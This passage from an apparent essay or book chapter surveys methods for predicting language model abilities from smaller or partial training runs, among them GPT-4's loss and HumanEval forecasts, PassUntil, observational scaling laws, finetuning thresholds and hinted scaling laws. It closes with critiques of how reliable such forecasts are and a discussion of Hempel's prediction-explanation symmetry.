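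## Methods built to predict abilities in advance

Most of the explanations so far came after the ability or failure had been observed. Other researchers have tried to predict what a larger model will be able to do, whether or not they can explain it. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4, and several groups have since published methods that outsiders can test.

### GPT-4's loss and coding score

OpenAI made two kinds of numerical forecast for GPT-4. One was of the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The team fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

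The other was GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. The pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, for a group of problems,

−average log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose a model passes 1% of the time, so that minus the logarithm is 4.6, and each tenfold increase in compute halves this number. The pass rate then rises to 10%, 32% and 56%. Someone who had seen only the models at 1% and 10% could calculate the other two.

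OpenAI fitted the formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report plots only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to the report, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

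OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, but it used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. It therefore predicted how quickly rare successes become common, and didn't cover problems that small models never solve. OpenAI also kept the details of its method secret, as Berti and colleagues point out, so nobody outside the company could repeat the forecast.

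### Counting rare successes

If the metric-choice account is right, small models that seem unable to do a task should occasionally succeed. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used these rare successes to make forecasts. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds once or twice, then divides successes by attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 0.005%. The program stops after about 100,000 attempts even if the model has not succeeded.

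The extrapolation assumes that the loss on every token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power law in the number of parameters, N. The success rate is then e^(−cN^−α), where c and α are constants. This is the metric-choice formula with the losses of all the tokens added together.

Researchers trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used the results to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted either one curve to the whole test or a separate curve to each problem. The second method also used the loss on the right answer, which helped with problems that the small models almost never solved.

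| Test | Training text | Actual score | One curve | A curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Code and general text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | Code and general text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and general text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline figure, an error of 0.05%, comes from the first row. The forecast in the last row is 19% too high, on a task that researchers often describe as emergent. The forecasts also cover only a small increase in scale. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the one before it. That model still failed at least 94% of the time on every test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the formula would hold once performance starts to rise steeply.

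Even so, Hu and colleagues used the metric-choice account to make forecasts that could have been badly wrong, and most were close.

The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide small improvements. It also failed to fit five of eight tasks in which a model had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On those five, success rates rose increasingly faster than the formula predicted. The other three had too few measurements to judge, because the smallest models never succeeded.

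Hu and colleagues proved that errors accumulating over several steps can't cause this acceleration. If every step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits the model, and improvement slows relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits for the same task, an idea from Varma and colleagues' work on grokking.

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters has one circuit that succeeds 0.1% of the time and improves slowly as the model grows, and another that succeeds 0.0001% of the time and improves quickly.

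| Parameters | Slowly improving circuit | Quickly improving circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 billion | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 100 billion | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 1 trillion | 2.9% | 18% |

If a model's score is that of its better circuit, a forecaster who had tested only the two smaller models would predict 2.9% for the largest. Its score would be 18%. A formula based on two circuits fitted the tasks with accelerating scores better than the original formula did, but it also has more adjustable constants. Hu and colleagues call their test of this idea superficial and did not use the idea to forecast anything.

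### Predicting one test from others

Few developers release enough sizes of one model to fit a reliable curve, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combines results from 77 public models in 21 families. It compares models by their scores on standard benchmarks rather than by compute alone, because some developers get much better results than others from the same amount of compute.

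They first reduced each model's scores to three numbers, which together captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first is roughly an average of all the scores and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second mostly reflects mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts these numbers into a score on another task.

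To test this, they fitted the curves to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks from the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to use a lower compute cut-off because too many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute. With so many models, the apparent jumps also turned out to be steep but smooth curves.

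Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them against future models. By September they had tested 20 new ones, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the curves' predictions were accurate. This is good evidence against overfitting, since the curves were published before those models existed.

However, the curves require a model's scores on the standard benchmarks, which nobody can measure until the model has been trained. A forecast made before training has to predict those scores too. This is possible because the three numbers rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within a model family, but it adds another source of error. The method is more immediately useful for predicting the results of expensive tests from cheap ones. For example, the researchers used a curve fitted to weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores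 on tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

### Finetuning small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to estimate how large a model has to be to do a task from a prompt, which extra training on Word in Context would not have shown. Finetuning means training an existing model further, here on examples of one task.

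They assumed that a model scores near chance until its overall loss, L, falls to a threshold, E, and that its score then rises in a straight line:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the score near chance and A is the slope. Finetuned models begin to improve at a higher loss, which means that weaker models can do the task. With more finetuning examples, the threshold moves further towards weaker models. If D is the number of examples, the threshold follows

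E(D) = k × log(D)^a + C

The researchers finetune small models on different numbers of examples and fit the constants k, a and C. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to get the threshold for a model without finetuning. Suppose k is 0.02, a is 1.5 and C is 1.7. The threshold is then a loss of 2.06 with 1,000 finetuning examples, 1.90 with 100, and 1.74 with a five-example prompt and no finetuning. If the best existing model has a loss of 1.9, its successor will need a loss about 0.16 lower before the ability appears.

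The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models. They fitted the formula to partly and fully trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, which all scored close to chance without finetuning. They then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true thresholds. The forecast was within 0.1 of the true threshold on all four benchmarks. To measure the horizon, they removed the most advanced versions of the small model until the forecasts failed.

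| Benchmark | Task | Horizon in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday questions | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 matters because loss changes slowly with model size. In a separate forecast for Llama 2, Snell and colleagues calculated that lowering the loss by 0.15 would take 4.6 times as many parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to an error in size of nearly a factor of three. Many of the forecasts were considerably closer than this, though one of the shorter-range forecasts for GSM8K narrowly failed.

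The researchers also knew where the jumps on these benchmarks were when they designed the method. They kept the larger models out of the fit, but they compared different formulas for E(D) on the same four benchmarks and found that this one generally worked best, so they may have chosen a formula that happens to suit these cases. A new benchmark on which no model had yet succeeded would be a better test.

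One such forecast concerned Llama 2's performance on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter version succeeded only 0.16% of the time. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Most explanations of emergent abilities did not specify the scale at which an ability would appear. But the forecast applies only to a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2, and the researchers had no such model to check it against.

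### Giving small models part of the solution

A more recent method predicts abilities much further ahead. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes a test easier by giving models part of a worked solution. The models see either the beginning of the solution or a version with some words hidden, but never the final answer. With enough help, even small models score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly as they get more help.

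The researchers found that showing a model part of the solution is roughly interchangeable with training it with more compute. Suppose a model trained with 10^20 FLOP gets half the questions right when shown 40% of each solution, and one trained with 10^21 FLOP needs only 30%. If every further factor of ten in compute lowers that share by another 10 percentage points, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will get half the questions right without help. The researchers fit a single S-shaped curve relating the score to both compute and help, then used it to predict the score of a large model with no help.

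They tested this on Delphi, a family of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Without help, scores on GSM8K stayed near zero up to about 10^22 FLOP, and the largest model scored 25.9%. Using only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, the method predicted this score to within 3 percentage points, a thousandfold extrapolation in compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced its error to 12 points. Across several model families and harder tests, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves.

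The most accurate Delphi forecast used a different kind of help, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token the small model wrote. All three kinds of help therefore require a person or another model to have already solved the problems. The main comparison also leaves out cases in which every model scored zero without help. Van Adrichem and colleagues considered these cases trivial to predict, but including them would show how often the method predicts an ability that does not appear.

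### Forecasts during a training run

Some methods predict the rest of a training run from its early part. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a small neural network that learned to do this from 144 public training runs, with scores on 66 tasks. The network uses a model's scores over the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of ordinary text, to predict the scores for the remaining 80%.

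The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the model's actual future loss. The network also did well on 13 tasks left out of its training, and on models with up to 12 billion parameters when it had been trained only on models with up to 1 billion. It also predicts a range for each score. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so its uncertainty estimates are fairly reliable.

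Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure how well a model predicts each next token in expert solutions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones. Using these measurements from early versions of a model, they forecast its accuracy after 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of other methods.

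These forecasts can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but only after it has paid for part of the run. A forecast of a single score can also be wrong because scores vary with the random seed.

### How often scores follow a trend

A successful forecast on a few benchmarks doesn't show that the same method will work on others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. After a simple mathematical adjustment, only 18 tasks (39%) had scores that rose in a straight line as loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to follow or showed no trend.

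The trends also depended on choices that seem unimportant, such as which text researchers use to measure loss. To compare models trained on different text, they have to measure loss on some third collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on one collection of web text, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, C4, when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on program code, the order reversed, although the models and their test scores were the same.

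The share of abilities that could be predicted may be higher than 39%. Some of the irregular tasks might follow an S-shaped curve, and a trend can be hidden when the models tested are too similar. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study but a clearer one in another with a wider range of models. More detailed measurements may also help. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports low errors on all 14 benchmarks tested, but its formula requires the loss on more than 200 separate collections of text.

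Still, a forecaster has to choose a method before seeing the large model's scores, and can't know whether to trust the line without a reliable way to tell the 18 tasks from the other 28.

### What developers use small runs for

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026), Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University say that researchers often can't predict abilities in advance, and recommend the more modest goal of using small runs to choose between model designs.

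If equal loss on the same data means equal abilities, a design that reaches a given loss with less compute also produces the associated abilities with less compute, even if the developer doesn't know what those abilities are. This no longer holds if the developer changes the training data.

Comparing model designs by extrapolating from small runs is risky. One study fitted separate scaling laws to different samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near those sizes but gave very different predictions far beyond them, mainly because the runs contained little information about the floor that loss approaches as models grow. In one comparison of two designs, which one was predicted to do better at very large sizes depended on whether the researchers assumed that both had the same floor.

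### Forecasts without explanations

Many of these methods predict an ability without explaining it, as a barometer predicts a storm. They therefore count against the half of the symmetry thesis that Hempel left open, that every adequate prediction is also a potential explanation. When Ruan and colleagues predicted models' scores on agent tests, programming scores were among the most useful inputs. Both scores depend on a model's training, and neither causes the other.

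Snell and colleagues say they don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that would otherwise happen later, or only reveal an ability the model already has. The neural network that predicts training curves is an even clearer example of prediction without explanation. About 90% of its advantage over S-shaped curves came from learning how scores had changed in other runs, which doesn't require knowing how a model does any of the tasks.

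Hempel could have replied, as he did about measles, that a prediction is inadequate without a genuine law behind it. Lourie and colleagues found that the trends can change with the text used to measure loss, which supports this reply because a law should not depend on that choice. But the forecasts are often accurate, and a developer may not mind whether they rest on a law.

The lack of an explanation matters most when a trend is about to change. Hu and colleagues warn that a curve fitted to early improvement may fail if a stronger circuit takes over in a larger model, and that nobody can rule this out without understanding how the model works. Their own formula has a partial explanation, because it follows from an account of why scores stay near zero and then rise. Howe's forecasts of induction heads also have one, because they rely on a known step in how these heads form.

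### Abilities nobody has named

All these methods require someone to specify the task first. OpenAI needed programming problems with automatic tests, Snell and colleagues needed examples for finetuning, and Ruan and colleagues needed weaker models' scores on the task. The network that predicts training curves can make predictions for an unfamiliar task, but only after someone has written the questions and tested the model on them during the first part of its training.

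Methods that use worked solutions are also hard to apply to problems that nobody has solved. Patel and colleagues suggest that human experts working with AI could write solutions in fields where models are not yet competent. That may work for designing drugs, where experts already know many of the steps, but a mathematician can't write out the proof of an open conjecture to forecast when a model will find it.

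A developer worried about a particular danger, such as a model writing malicious software, can build a test for it and try to forecast the result. But nobody would have built a test for R1-Zero's habit of rechecking its work unless they had already thought training might produce it.
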